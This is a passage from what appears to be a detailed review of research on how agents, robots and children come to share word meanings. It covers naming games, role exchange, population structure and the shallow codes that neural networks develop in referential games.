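(An asker that guessed at random among the values of the right attributes would get both right about 6% of the time and at least one right about 44% of the time.)

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies as a code for the whole object. A new object had no agreed code, so the asker usually got at least one value wrong.

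The asker had three symbols and the answerer had twelve, enough to give each attribute and each value its own symbol. Instead, the asker's first symbol indicated a pair of attributes, such as colour and shape, and its second had no consistent use. The answerer's two replies together stood for a pair of values, and the same reply meant different things in different rounds. Such codes were possible because twelve symbols allow 144 pairs of replies, far more than the 16 possible answers to each task.

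With four symbols, there are exactly 16 pairs of replies. The answerer also no longer had a memory, so it could not use its second reply to complete a code begun in the first. Under these restrictions, the agents developed separate signals. The asker used X for colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answerer replied with the value of the requested attribute. Accuracy rose from 40% to 80% within 25 rounds of training, when most of the signals acquired their meanings.

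Kottur and colleagues conclude that agents do not develop such a language unless they need it. The experiment supports this for small networks trained from scratch, but it can't show whether the smaller vocabulary or the loss of memory mattered more, since both changed at once. Even in the last condition, the agents failed a quarter of the tests on new objects, mostly because the answerer gave a wrong reply to a suitable question.

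The replies also differ from words such as "red". The symbol 1 meant blue after question X and triangle after question Y, so it had no meaning on its own. The question limited what a reply could mean, but a listener who missed it could not have recognised 1 as a colour word.

Kottur and colleagues also gave the agents each attribute and value as a separate symbol, so the agents never had to discover that colour and shape are different things. Smith's agents formed categories from their own perceptions but had no words for channels. No population in these experiments develops words for both channels and features from perception alone.

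### What children know about colour words

Children can know which words answer "What colour is this?" before they can apply those words correctly. Sandhofer and Smith (1999), in *Learning color words involves learning a system of mappings*, followed 13 two-year-olds who did not know any colour words, testing them every three weeks for up to six months. At the first session, the children named about 1% of colours correctly, but gave a wrong colour word 42% of the time. When an experimenter asked for "the red one", they did no better than chance.

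The average rate of wrong colour words was at least 40% in every session. When asked "What size is it?", children gave wrong size words at most 12% of the time and more often named the object. Yet from the start they understood "big" and "little" better than chance. Children can therefore learn words for sizes without first connecting them to the word "size".

Sandhofer and Smith suggest that the difference comes from how parents talk. Parents often ask "What colour is this?" but rarely "What size is this?". Instead, they ask questions such as "Is it big or little?". Children also know fewer size words, which leaves less room for error. In a follow-up, they suggest that the cause is not specific to young children.

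*The Enigma of Number* likens sighted children's early use of colour words to that of blind children. Both can say "yellow banana" but cannot use "yellow" to pick out an unfamiliar object by its colour. This too suggests that children first learn which words go together. Sandhofer and Smith think these associations help children learn colour words, which in turn draw their attention to colour. As evidence, they cite children who knew some colour words but could not match a red cup to a red cat.

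Wagner, Dobkins and Barner argue in *Color word learning is a gradual inductive process* (2012) that children know more than such tests show. On their account, children already understand that colour words describe colours when they start using them, but only slowly learn where one colour ends and the next begins. They asked 98 children, with an average age of three, to name 11 colours twice, once on toy fish and once in a book.

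When children used a colour word wrongly, they usually also applied it to the right colour, for example calling both red and orange things "red". This was true of 76% of the misused words, against 5% expected by chance. Among the eight children who used no colour word as adults do, the figure was still 72%, against 23% expected by chance.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Sandhofer and Smith chose children who did not know colour words, while most of the children in the later study were older and knew some. Wagner and colleagues also left out six children who used the same colour word throughout. Such children most clearly know what kind of word the question calls for without knowing what the word means. A child may first learn that "red" answers the question, then roughly which colours it covers, and only later its exact limits.

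Tillman, Wagner and Barner (2024), in *Introducing Mr. Three*, tested whether children find it especially hard to take a colour as a word's meaning. Some children who did not know "purple" learned to identify "Mr. Purple", a giraffe with purple spots, while others learned to identify "the giraffe with purple spots". A child can learn the name just by noticing the colour, but to learn the adjective, the child has to understand that it means the colour. The two groups, 56 children in all, did equally well. In a similar study of number with 144 children, "Mr. Three" was easier to learn than "three spots".

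For colour, then, choosing the right kind of meaning added no measurable difficulty. The phrase "with purple spots" may have helped, since it shows that "purple" describes the spots. Here too, familiar words limit what a new one can mean.

### How mistakes spread and what corrects them

If learners use some words to work out others, one mistake can lead to more. Suppose the first two replies to "wabe?" had been "tomiru" for a large red ball and "sodipa" for a small blue one. The learner might decide that the question is about size and take the replies to mean large and small. It might then take "kelu", said of a medium-sized green cone, to mean medium-sized. These wrong conclusions make each other look more plausible.

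Hearing "tomiru" in reply to "wabe?" about a small red ball would contradict the whole set of conclusions. A learner that remembers how it reached them can revise them all together, but Loetzsch's agents keep no such record. In one game, the speaker said "vaquero rixate". The hearer knew only one of the words and misunderstood it, so it probably gave the other a wrong meaning too. The agents have to correct each word separately, by using it in other scenes and with other words until the better meaning has succeeded in more games.

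Mutual exclusivity can make mistakes last longer. A learner that has wrongly settled on "near" as the meaning of "tomiru" will reject that meaning for the word that does mean "near". It must be able to change the old entry when a new word arrives. Reisenauer and colleagues leave open how far people can apply mutual exclusivity to words they have already heard.

In one experiment that Smith reviews, learning a new word did not immediately narrow children's use of an earlier one. The psychologist Merriman taught children a nonsense name for an unfamiliar object and asked which other objects it could refer to. Some of the children then learned a different name for one of those objects, but they were no more likely than the rest to stop applying the first name to it.

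Wagner and colleagues think children narrow their colour words gradually, as they learn contrasting ones. A child who calls orange things "red" would stop after learning "orange". In their study, 26% of errors involved neighbouring colours among children with no adult-like colour words, compared with 82% among those with seven to nine. The rate expected by chance also rose, from 18% to 54%, which would account for part of the increase. Each group contained different children, so the study did not show any one child's words becoming narrower.

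## How a population comes to share meanings

In a population's first games, agents that have never met invent different words for the same thing. Most of these words have to disappear before the population has a single vocabulary, even though each agent observes only its own games. The agents also have to mean the same thing by the words that remain, which winning the game does not guarantee.

### How rival names disappear

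Competition between words is easiest to follow in the Naming Game, which researchers have since also run with language models. The objects are already known, so the agents only have to settle on a name for each. In the simplest version, which *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) and *Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions* (2018) both describe, each agent keeps a plain list of names for an object.

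1. The speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer's list does not contain the name, the game fails and the hearer adds it.
3. If the hearer's list does contain the name, the game succeeds and both agents delete all their other names for the object.

Suppose the speaker's list is "bako" and "dile", and the hearer's is "bako" and "femu". If the speaker says "bako", the exchange succeeds and both agents delete their other names. If it says "dile", the exchange fails and the hearer adds that name to its list. Speakers are more likely to choose a name that is on many lists, and hearers are more likely to know it, so it displaces its rivals and becomes even more common.

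The agents have no reason to prefer one name to another, so names differ only in when an agent invented them. *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) reports 100,000 simulations with 1,000 agents, in which a name invented early was more likely to be the last one left, presumably because it had more time to spread.

Deleting every rival after one success is drastic, and in many models the agents adjust scores instead, as Steels and Belpaeme's colour agents did. According to Wellens, one of the first strategies relied on each name's frequency, and researchers soon added lateral inhibition, in which agents also lower the scores of a successful word's competitors. In *Perspective alignment in spatial language*, for example, scores change by 0.05 at a time, and the competitors are links between the same word and other meanings.

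The same rule can work against synonyms. If an agent's scores for "bako" and "dile" are both 0.5, two successes with "bako" change them to 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent then prefers "bako" when it speaks. *Complexity Reduction in the Negotiation of New Lexical Conventions* reports that deletion and inhibition produce similar dynamics, although inhibition has three parameters to set and deletion has none.

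All these rules require both agents to know whether a game succeeded. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* explicitly assumes that they can tell from what happens next in their shared surroundings. In the Naming Game, a success also shows that the agents share a meaning, because the designers have supplied the objects and each agent uses one list for both speaking and hearing. Without these two conditions, agents can succeed in every game and still interpret their signals differently.

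### Full success with opposite meanings

In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) put the two agents in separate environments. They wanted to model partners that perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines, and chose the extreme case in which the partners observe almost nothing in common. The sender sees a red or green light and sends a signal. The receiver, which cannot see the light, opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one right action, and both agents receive a reward of 1 if the receiver performs it and −1 if not. The sender never sees the action, and neither agent knows which action is right for which colour.

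Every agent acts as both sender and receiver and keeps separate records for the two roles. As a sender, it adds up the rewards each signal has earned with each colour. As a receiver, it adds up the rewards each action has earned after each signal. It favours the choices with the highest totals but makes some random choices, which become rarer and stop after 5,000 games.

Because the two records are separate, a pair can settle on a code in which red is the signal to open the switch and green is the signal to close it.

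| | Sees red | Sees green | Hears "bako" | Hears "dile" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | says "bako" | says "dile" | closes | opens |
| Agent 2 | says "dile" | says "bako" | opens | closes |

Every game between these agents succeeds, whichever agent speaks and whatever the colour. But agent 1 says "bako" for red, and when it hears "bako" it closes the switch, which is the right action for green. If it assumed that agent 2 also said "bako" for red, it would wrongly conclude from their successful games that red calls for closing the switch.

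This successful misunderstanding differs from the one over "lu", which one agent took to mean "lower" and the other "left". Those agents could see the same board, and a more varied scene would have revealed the mismatch. In this case the two agents already meet every possible situation, so no further game between them can reveal it.

Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 games in each run. By the end, pairs earned the full reward, but their interpretations matched only 48% of the time. The receiver almost always did what the sender would have done given the same signal in about 40% of runs, and almost never did in another 40%.

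The researchers then added a third agent and continued for 10,000 games. The average reward fell and recovered only to 0.80, which corresponds to success in about 90% of games because the reward for each game is 1 or −1. Populations that had started with shared interpretations returned to full success, while most of the others did not.

In the table, the newcomer hears "bako" from agent 1 for red and from agent 2 for green, so it will misunderstand one of them however it interprets the word. If the original pair kept its code, the newcomer could succeed in only half its games. The whole population would succeed in two-thirds of games, for an average reward of 0.33. With half the populations at that level and the other half at 1, the overall average would be 0.67. The observed average was 0.80, so some misaligned populations probably repaired part of their code.

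The original agents have little reason to change, because their successes with each other offset their failures with the newcomer. They have also accumulated large reward totals from earlier games and stopped making random choices. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that misaligned agents cannot learn to coordinate with new partners. That holds for the learning rule they used, but agents that gave old rewards less weight, or that started exploring again after repeated failures, might recover.

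### Why a third agent changes the outcome

Populations that began with three agents had no such trouble, as long as every agent played with every other.

| First 10,000 games | Reward | Alignment | Change | Reward after 10,000 more games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 48% | A third agent joins | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all playing with one another | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 |
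| Three agents, two of which never play together | 0.99 | 68% | All pairs allowed | 0.71 |
| Four agents in two groups, playing only across groups | maximum | 64% | All pairs allowed | 0.68 |

The reason is clearest with two colours, two signals and agents that always succeed. An agent's speaking code is the signal it sends for each colour. Its hearing code is the colour each signal stands for, as shown by the action the agent performs when it receives that signal. If agent 2 always responds correctly to agent 1, agent 2's hearing code must match agent 1's speaking code.

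With only two agents, each agent's hearing code matches the other's speaking code, but the two speaking codes need not match. Only two speaking codes are possible ("bako" for red or "bako" for green), so the agents choose the same one by chance about half the time.

Suppose a third agent joins and plays with both. It has one hearing code for understanding agents 1 and 2, so those two must use the same speaking code. Agent 1 must likewise understand agents 2 and 3 with one hearing code, so they must also share a speaking code. All three speaking codes are therefore the same. Each agent's hearing code matches its partners' speaking code, so it also matches the agent's own.

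If agents 2 and 3 never play together, one step of the argument fails. Agent 1 has to understand both of them, so agents 2 and 3 use words the same way. Both have to understand agent 1, so they also interpret words the same way. But agent 1 can still speak in the opposite code. Agents 2 and 3 then always agree with each other, and each agrees with agent 1 half the time. The average across the three pairs is two-thirds, close to the observed 68%.

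Four agents in two groups of two give the same average, because two of the six pairs always agree and four agree half the time. The observed average was 64%. Members of the same group were 86% aligned before they had played together, because they had talked to the same outsiders.

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that agents come to share interpretations only if there are at least three of them and every agent can play with every other. They report the same conclusion for a game with unequal rewards and for another with three states and three actions.

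In the idealised case, the second condition is sufficient but stronger than necessary. When neighbours in a chain of agents play together in both roles, each agent's speaking code must match its neighbour's hearing code, which must match the speaking code of the next agent along. Agents two steps apart therefore share a speaking code. If the chain returns to its starting point after an odd number of steps, the first agent's speaking code must also match its own hearing code. The pairings therefore only need to connect the whole population and include one closed loop with an odd number of agents.

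Five agents in a ring, each playing only with its two neighbours, would have to share a code, but four would not, because they form two groups and each agent plays only with members of the other group. The researchers' practical advice also doesn't require every pair to play. They suggest setting up a team of three agents that all play with one another, and assuming that any agent that succeeds with one of the three shares their interpretations.

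The argument assumes that every game succeeds, agents use one code with all partners and there are no spare signals. If agents could recognise their partners, for example, they could use a different code with each one.

### Pairs and larger groups of neural networks

Neural networks also behave differently in pairs than in groups of three. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019) introduces a game in which two agents each see a random half of an image. They exchange messages, and then each chooses which of ten captions describes the whole image. They succeed if both choose correctly.

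Graesser and colleagues had each agent play with itself to test whether it used the same code for speaking and listening. Agents trained in pairs often succeeded with their partner, but succeeded with themselves only 10% of the time, no better than chance. In groups of three, four, five, eight and ten, where every agent played with every other, agents did as well with themselves as with others. The agents had no built-in link between speaking and listening, so the additional partners must have produced it.

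The pair result explains a puzzling finding in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019). In the paper's game, one agent receives a fruit and the other receives two tools, such as a knife and a spoon. The agents take turns sending one of ten symbols until either of them picks a tool. Both earn a reward if the chosen tool is the better one for that fruit. The fruit and the first turn are assigned at random, so both agents learn every role.

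The agents picked the better tool in 97% of games, and in 95% when the type of fruit had not appeared in training. Agents that could not exchange messages reached 88% with both familiar and new fruit, because some tools are useful for most fruit. When an agent played with a copy of itself, its success fell to 67% with familiar fruit and 65% with new fruit. This was worse than playing without messages, so its own messages seem to have misled it.

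Bouchacourt and Baroni checked whether the two agents' codes still partly overlapped. They trained a program to identify the fruit and the tools from the messages in games where agent A had the fruit and agent B had the tools. They tested it on games with the same objects but the roles reversed. The program did no better than guessing from how common each object was. The two agents had kept separate dialects, although they had identical designs and had learned both roles.

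Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that symmetry is not enough to produce a common language, but they trained only pairs, so their result does not show whether symmetric agents in a larger group would keep separate dialects. A review, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), connects the two studies and notes that a third agent was enough to produce a shared code in the captions game. Bouchacourt and Baroni planned to test larger groups on their own game.

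Larger groups do not always end up with one language. Graesser and colleagues first trained five communities of five agents separately, then linked them in a chain so that each community played only with its neighbours. Adjacent communities came to understand each other almost as well as members of the same community did, but the communities at the two ends could not understand each other at all. When every community was linked to every other, they all understood one another.

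The idealised argument implies that even the chain should have a single language, since it connects all the agents and each community contains loops of three. But the argument requires perfect success, and these agents often failed. The researchers measured how long a community took to reach an average success rate of only 75%. If neighbours can tolerate small differences, those differences can add up along the chain until the languages at its two ends have nothing in common. A "misunderstanding detection" team could fail in the same way if its members usually but not always succeeded with the agents they tested.

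The amount of contact mattered too. In another experiment, two separately trained communities of ten agents started playing together. Each agent could play with only some members of the other community, and the researchers varied the proportion of cross-community pairs.

| Share of cross-community pairs that could play | Success across communities after 200,000 plays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42% |
| 15% | 51% |
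| 20% | 66% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 75% | 66% |

Once a fifth of the possible pairs could play, adding more connections made no difference, and even agents with no direct contact learned to understand the other community. When one community was clearly larger, its language replaced the other community's. Communities of nearly equal size developed a mixture of both languages, which had less variety in how agents expressed things than either original language.

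A larger population does not by itself develop a better language or take longer to develop one. Graesser and colleagues found that agents in groups of different sizes each needed about the same number of plays, between 150,000 and 200,000, to reach 75% success. *To Populate Is To Regulate* (Fitzgerald, 2019) used a different game to compare populations of two, six and ten agents, with half the agents in each only speaking and half only listening. It then tested how well what the agents had learned about images helped new pairs communicate about unfamiliar images. Both larger populations did better than the single pair, but six agents did clearly better than ten. Each agent had the same number of training sessions with partners at every population size, so the population of ten was more loosely connected. The experiment was preliminary, with only four pairs tested for each size.

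### Speaking and hearing with the same knowledge

A hearer who gives each signal a single meaning cannot understand two speakers who use the same signal for opposite things. If there are only two signals, both speakers must use the same code to be understood. If there are spare signals, the speakers can use different ones for the same thing, and the hearer can learn them all. The population then communicates well without a common vocabulary. For a common vocabulary to form, agents need some reason to use the signals they have heard others use.

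Van Eecke and Beuls (2020), in *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argued that agents should therefore take both roles and connect them, so that an agent can say what it has learned as a hearer and understand what it has said as a speaker. The robots met this requirement because each had a single lexicon for both roles. Toquebiau and colleagues built the same connection into the neural agents that choose words by how well the words distinguish the topic from the other objects. Each agent uses the same two networks, one for objects and one for symbols, in both roles, so anything it learns from listening also changes how it speaks.

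The speaker gives each symbol w a discrimination score for the topic t:

δ(t, w) = sim(t, w) − ln Σᵢ e^(sim(i, w)),

where sim measures how well the symbol fits an object, and the sum covers every object in view except the topic. Suppose a symbol's similarity is 5 for the topic and 2 and 1 for the other two objects. Subtracting only the closest rival would give 3. The formula gives about 2.7, because the third object also counts a little. The speaker then chooses a symbol at random, with much higher probabilities for symbols with high scores.

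After each game, the agents learn in three ways:

- **Speaking.** If the game succeeded, the speaker becomes more likely to use that symbol in similar scenes. If the game failed, the speaker changes nothing.
- **Understanding.** The hearer, which learns the topic even after a failure, adjusts its networks so that the symbol fits the topic better and the other objects less well.
- **Imitation.** The hearer also becomes more likely to choose the speaker's symbol itself if it has to describe that topic in that scene. In the main experiments, this counts for a fifth as much as understanding.

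The probabilities of all symbols add up to 1, so making one symbol more likely makes the others less likely. This is the neural-network counterpart of lateral inhibition.

Toquebiau and colleagues compared these agents with populations in which half the agents only spoke and half only listened. The table shows results after two million games with ten agents and ten faces in view. The faces come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Coherence is the probability that two agents choose the same symbol for the same topic in the same scene.

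| Roles | Weight of imitation | Success | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Both | 0.2 | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Both | 1 | 89.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixed | 0 | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Fixed | 0.2 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| Fixed | 1 | 76.6% | 33.8% |

In the study's main comparison, agents that took both roles reached 83% coherence, while agents with fixed roles reached 14%. Only the first group imitated, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of exchanging roles from the effect of imitation. When neither group imitated, coherence was 68% and 14%, and when both imitated equally, it was 83% and 19%. Most of the difference therefore comes from exchanging roles. Imitation raises coherence but lowers success somewhat, especially at full weight.

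The researchers also trained both kinds of population until 95% of games succeeded. Coherence was then 74% when agents played both roles and 16% when roles were fixed, so the gap was not simply due to fixed-role agents being less successful. The fixed-role population needed about 20 million games to reach that success rate, compared with 500,000 for the other population. The fixed-role hearers had learned each speaker's separate vocabulary.

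Experiments with different numbers of available symbols support the explanation about spare signals. When agents had fixed roles, coherence was 81% with ten symbols, 18% with 100 and 6% with 500. When agents took both roles, coherence stayed above 81% with any number from 35 to 500, and they always ended up using between 31 and 35 symbols regularly. Ten symbols were too few for the task, and even agents that took both roles succeeded in only 76% of games with that number. A designer could make fixed-role agents agree by limiting their vocabulary, but would have to know in advance how many symbols the task required.

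Role exchange did not produce a common language in the tool-and-fruit game. Those agents learned in pairs and used separate parts of their networks to read and write messages, whereas Toquebiau and colleagues' agents had many partners and used the same networks for both roles. The experiments did not test these two differences separately. By the argument about codes, either having many partners or sharing networks between roles should help. An agent that must use the same code to speak and hear cannot adopt the opposite codes in the table of red and green lights, even with a single partner.

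Population size made little difference. In the two-object game, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents reached 99%, 97% and 96% success after the same number of games per agent. Coherence in the two smaller populations was within a percentage point of coherence in the largest.

### What newcomers learn and what symbols cover

Coherence makes a language easier for a newcomer to learn. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents on a colour game, with different amounts of imitation, until they reached 95% success. They then added an agent that only listened. It needed about 10,000 games on average to reach the same success rate in populations that had not imitated, but fewer than 5,000 in those that had imitated at full weight. The researchers point out that a more coherent population uses fewer symbols, more consistently. The experiment does not show how much each difference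 helped.

To find out what the symbols stood for, the researchers recorded 100,000 games with new CelebA faces. People had labelled the photographs with 40 attributes, such as "smiling" or "wearing hat", but the agents never saw these labels. For each symbol, the researchers calculated how much more often each attribute applied to the topic than to the other faces in view.

The symbols captured groups of attributes that tend to occur together. Symbol 71 went with smiling, young, blond-haired faces, symbol 93 with grey-haired male faces that were not young, and symbol 57 with younger men who had light facial hair. The labels cover only what people chose to record, so the symbols may also reflect the background colour, the lighting or the angle of the head.

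When a symbol stands for a bundle of attributes, agents can differ in which attributes they rely on. One agent might use symbol 93 mainly for grey hair and another mainly for age, and they would still choose the same symbol for most faces. Coherence would be high because it measures only which symbols agents choose. Similarly, the robots' meanings for "murifo" overlapped only partly, but this was enough for them to succeed in many games. Faces of young people with grey hair would reveal the difference between the two agents, but Toquebiau and colleagues did not test agents on faces selected to separate attributes that usually go together.

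## What the signals of neural network agents refer to

In the experiment with celebrity faces, the agents' success could not show whether a symbol corresponded to grey hair, age or the lighting of the photograph. This problem is easier to study with only two neural networks, one that always speaks and one that always listens. In these referential games, the images other than the target are called distractors.

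### What the reward teaches

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained two networks to play a five-step game with pairs of photographs.

1. A separate network, which has already learned to recognise objects, converts both photographs into lists of numbers.
2. The speaker receives both lists, with the target's first. It gives each of its 10 or 100 symbols a probability and sends one at random according to those probabilities.
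3. The hearer receives the symbol and the two lists in random order. It calculates how well the symbol matches each image and picks one at random, favouring the better match.
4. Both networks earn a reward of 1 if the hearer picks the target, and 0 otherwise.
5. A learning rule called Reinforce adjusts the connections in both networks so that choices that earned a reward become more likely.

The symbols start without meanings. Suppose the target is a brown dog with bright sky in the upper corner of the picture, the distractor is a grey car in a dark garage, and the speaker happens to send symbol 7. If the hearer guesses the dog, both networks become more likely to use symbol 7 the same way for similar images. But "animal", "brown" and "bright upper corner" all distinguish the dog from the car, and the reward is 1 whichever feature the networks respond to.

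Later games can separate these properties. If the target is a white cat and the distractor is a brown sofa, a speaker that uses symbol 7 for animals will mislead a hearer that uses it for brown things. Such failures push the two networks to use the symbol for the same property, but that property need not be "animal". If both use symbol 7 for brown things, the speaker can send a different symbol for the cat and still earn the full reward.

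The images that share a symbol need not have any property in common. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved this for games in which the speaker sees only the target and chance selects the distractors. Suppose there is one distractor, and the speaker uses symbol 1 for a share p₁ of all images, symbol 2 for a share p₂, and so on. A hearer that knows this code can go wrong only if the distractor has the same symbol as the target, in which case it has to guess. Its success rate is therefore

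1 − ½(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …).

With ten equally common symbols, the formula gives a success rate of 95%. The result depends on how often the speaker uses each symbol, not on which images share it. A speaker could therefore sort photographs into ten equal groups at random and do as well as one that sorted them by kind.

The proof assumes a hearer that can learn any code. No hearer could work out which random pile a new image belonged to, so testing on new images rules out random piles, but not a simple visual rule such as "bright upper corner", which a hearer can apply to any new image.

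Ben Zion and colleagues also analysed a game in which the hearer has to reproduce the target and is penalised by the squared distance between its attempt and the target. The hearer's best attempt is the average of all images that share the message, so the speaker does best by giving the same message to images that are close together. They trained agents on both games, using pictures of single coloured shapes. After the reproduction game, images with the same message varied 48% less than randomly grouped ones, compared with 18% less after the choosing game. But the agents from the choosing game picked the target from 41 images more often (62% against 32%).

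Training agents to reproduce the target image does not guarantee human-like meanings either. The distance measure determines which images count as close, and one that compares pixels may place two photographs with bright upper corners closer together than two photographs of dogs.

### Photographs and noise

Lazaridou and colleagues used photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars, from 20 broader categories. After training, the hearer picked the target in at least 99% of games. To find out whether the symbols followed the categories, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol the speaker used most often for them. They calculated purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. If a symbol covers six animals, three vehicles and one fruit, its group has a purity of 60%.

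In the most word-like result, the speaker used 58 symbols with a purity of 46%, compared with 19% for randomly assigned symbols. Speakers with a more generic design used only two symbols, which roughly separated living from non-living things, and still succeeded in 99% of games. By the formula above, two symbols allow at most 75% success if the speaker sees only the target, but these speakers also saw the distractor and could compare the two images. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out that comparing the average brightness of part of each image might require only two symbols. One could mean that the target is the brighter image and the other that it is the darker.

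Lazaridou and colleagues then changed the game so that the networks could not rely on details of a particular photograph. The speaker and hearer received different pictures of the same kinds of object, for example a Chihuahua for the speaker and a Boston terrier for the hearer. Success was still between 92% and 100%. The researchers report a small increase in purity, from 41% to 45% in one set-up. However, the purity of randomly assigned symbols rose more, from 18% to 24%, so the margin over chance shrank. The margin shrank in three of the four set-ups that allow a direct comparison, so the increase in purity is weak evidence that the change led to more general meanings.

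Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated both games, training 100 pairs of networks on each. They then tested the best pair from each game on noise, using random numbers in place of the numbers that describe a photograph. A hearer that guessed would succeed half the time.

| Trained with | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
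| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Random numbers do not depict dogs or cars, so the networks must have coordinated on something other than kinds of object. Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the signals express comparisons between low-level properties of the two images. This is probably right for noise, but the signals could still have been related to the objects in photographs. Animals and vehicles differ in colour and texture, so comparisons of low-level properties could explain both the purity scores and the success on noise.

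Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped the target and distractor in 1,000 pairs of noise inputs, and the speaker's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of them. They take this to suggest that the speaker compares the inputs instead of describing one of them. But a speaker that described only the target, using dozens of symbols, would also change its symbol after most swaps. Keeping the target and replacing the distractor would be more informative, because only a speaker that takes the distractor into account would then change its symbol.

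*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) likens such shallow codes to hashes, arbitrary fingerprints of the images. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tried to discourage them. Their speaker saw only the target, and the hearer had to find it among 128 photographs. In some runs, the researchers randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred the photographs during training so that the speaker and hearer saw different versions of the target. They also varied whether the two agents shared one vision network.

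| Training pictures | Shared vision network | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | no | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Unaltered | yes | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered | no | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered | yes | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

(A guess would succeed 0.8% of the time.)

Training the agents on altered pictures eliminated their success on noise, but it also lowered their scores on photographs, by about 10 percentage points for familiar kinds of object and about 19 for new kinds. The agents trained on unaltered pictures seem to have scored higher partly by using details that people would not name. They also did almost as well on 80 new kinds of object as on familiar ones, so success with new kinds is poor evidence that a signal names a kind of object. Failure on noise does not prove this either, because a signal for furry texture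 would also fail on noise.

### Similarity inside the networks

Each agent converts an image into its own list of numbers, called a representation. Bouchacourt and Baroni compared these representations using a method from neuroscience. For every pair of images, they calculated how similar the two were in the speaker's representations, in the hearer's and in the original input. They then ranked the pairs from most to least similar in each case and scored how closely the rankings matched. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

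When the networks had learned to communicate about identical photographs, the speaker's and hearer's representations had a similarity score of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the speaker's representations. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity was 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the speaker's representations. With different photographs, the two agents' representations scored 0.90 with each other and still only about 0.4 with the input.

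Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found the same drift in agents that used DINOv2, a newer vision network, and in agents that used two other vision networks. To test whether the drift caused the shallow signals, they added a training penalty that applied whenever the order of similarities differed between the speaker, the hearer and the input.

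The penalty kept the agents' representations close to the input without reducing their success on ordinary photographs. But the agents still did better than chance on noise, and they did no better than before on Winoground, a collection of difficult picture pairs, such as pictures of "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". Preventing the drift was not enough to give the signals human-like meanings, because the penalty affects how the networks represent an image but not which part of that representation the speaker expresses in its message.

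A low score also does not show that the meanings are hard to interpret. A network that represented only colour would match the input poorly, since it would treat a red ball and a red car as alike, but people could easily understand its signals.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also question topographic similarity, a popular measure of structure in emergent languages that is high when similar images receive similar messages. In ordinary training, it correlated strongly (0.84) with how closely the two agents' representations matched. The penalty raised topographic similarity too, but the agents' results on Winoground did not improve, so a high value does not show that messages describe the content of an image.

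### Which distinctions the distractors require

If all the distractors are cars, a signal for "animal" is enough to identify a Dalmatian. If they include cats, the speaker needs "dog", and if they include other dogs, it needs "Dalmatian". *Emergence of hierarchical reference systems in multi-agent communication* (2022) criticises standard referential games for ignoring this need for different levels of detail.

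In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues showed how distractors affect which objects share a message. In one study, the agents received lists of attributes, such as "has a tail" or "is black", instead of photographs. The speaker saw only the target, and the hearer had to pick it from five objects. With messages of at most two symbols, the speaker used 31 messages for 363 objects, and the agents succeeded in 92% of games. With four random distractors, 31 equally common messages would allow about 94% success even if the objects that shared a message had nothing in common, so the success rate is little evidence of what the messages meant.

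The researchers first chose distractors at random, then chose ones that often appear in photographs with the target, so that a goat was more likely to come with a sheep and a cow than with a bicycle. In a version that allowed up to five symbols, the median similarity between the attributes of objects that shared a message was 0.43 with random distractors and 0.17 with realistic ones. The more realistic setting thus produced groupings that would make less sense to a person. A speaker that often has to distinguish goats from sheep needs different messages for them, but it can safely use one message for goats and bicycles if the two rarely appear together.

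*Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) reports a simulation in which signals were ambiguous out of context but still allowed near-perfect communication. It also reports that the speaker apparently has to take the context into account.

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) defines four levels of difficulty for photographs by how similar the target is to the distractors. Künkele and Dobnik (2025), in *Learning to Refer*, instead generated three-dimensional scenes so that they could control which attributes the objects shared. The speaker received a separate picture of each object, with the target first. The hearer received the whole scene and had to mark the target's location. The score was the share of the hearer's probability that fell on the correct area.

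| Distractors | Random messages | Best invented language | Language set-ups at least 20 points above random messages | Hearer trained on human-language descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with random attributes | 62% | 96% | 17 of 20 | 95% |
| Four, with random attributes | 50% | 84% | 5 of 20 | 92% |
| Six to nine, differing from the target only in colour | 42% | 68% | 2 of 20 | 95% |

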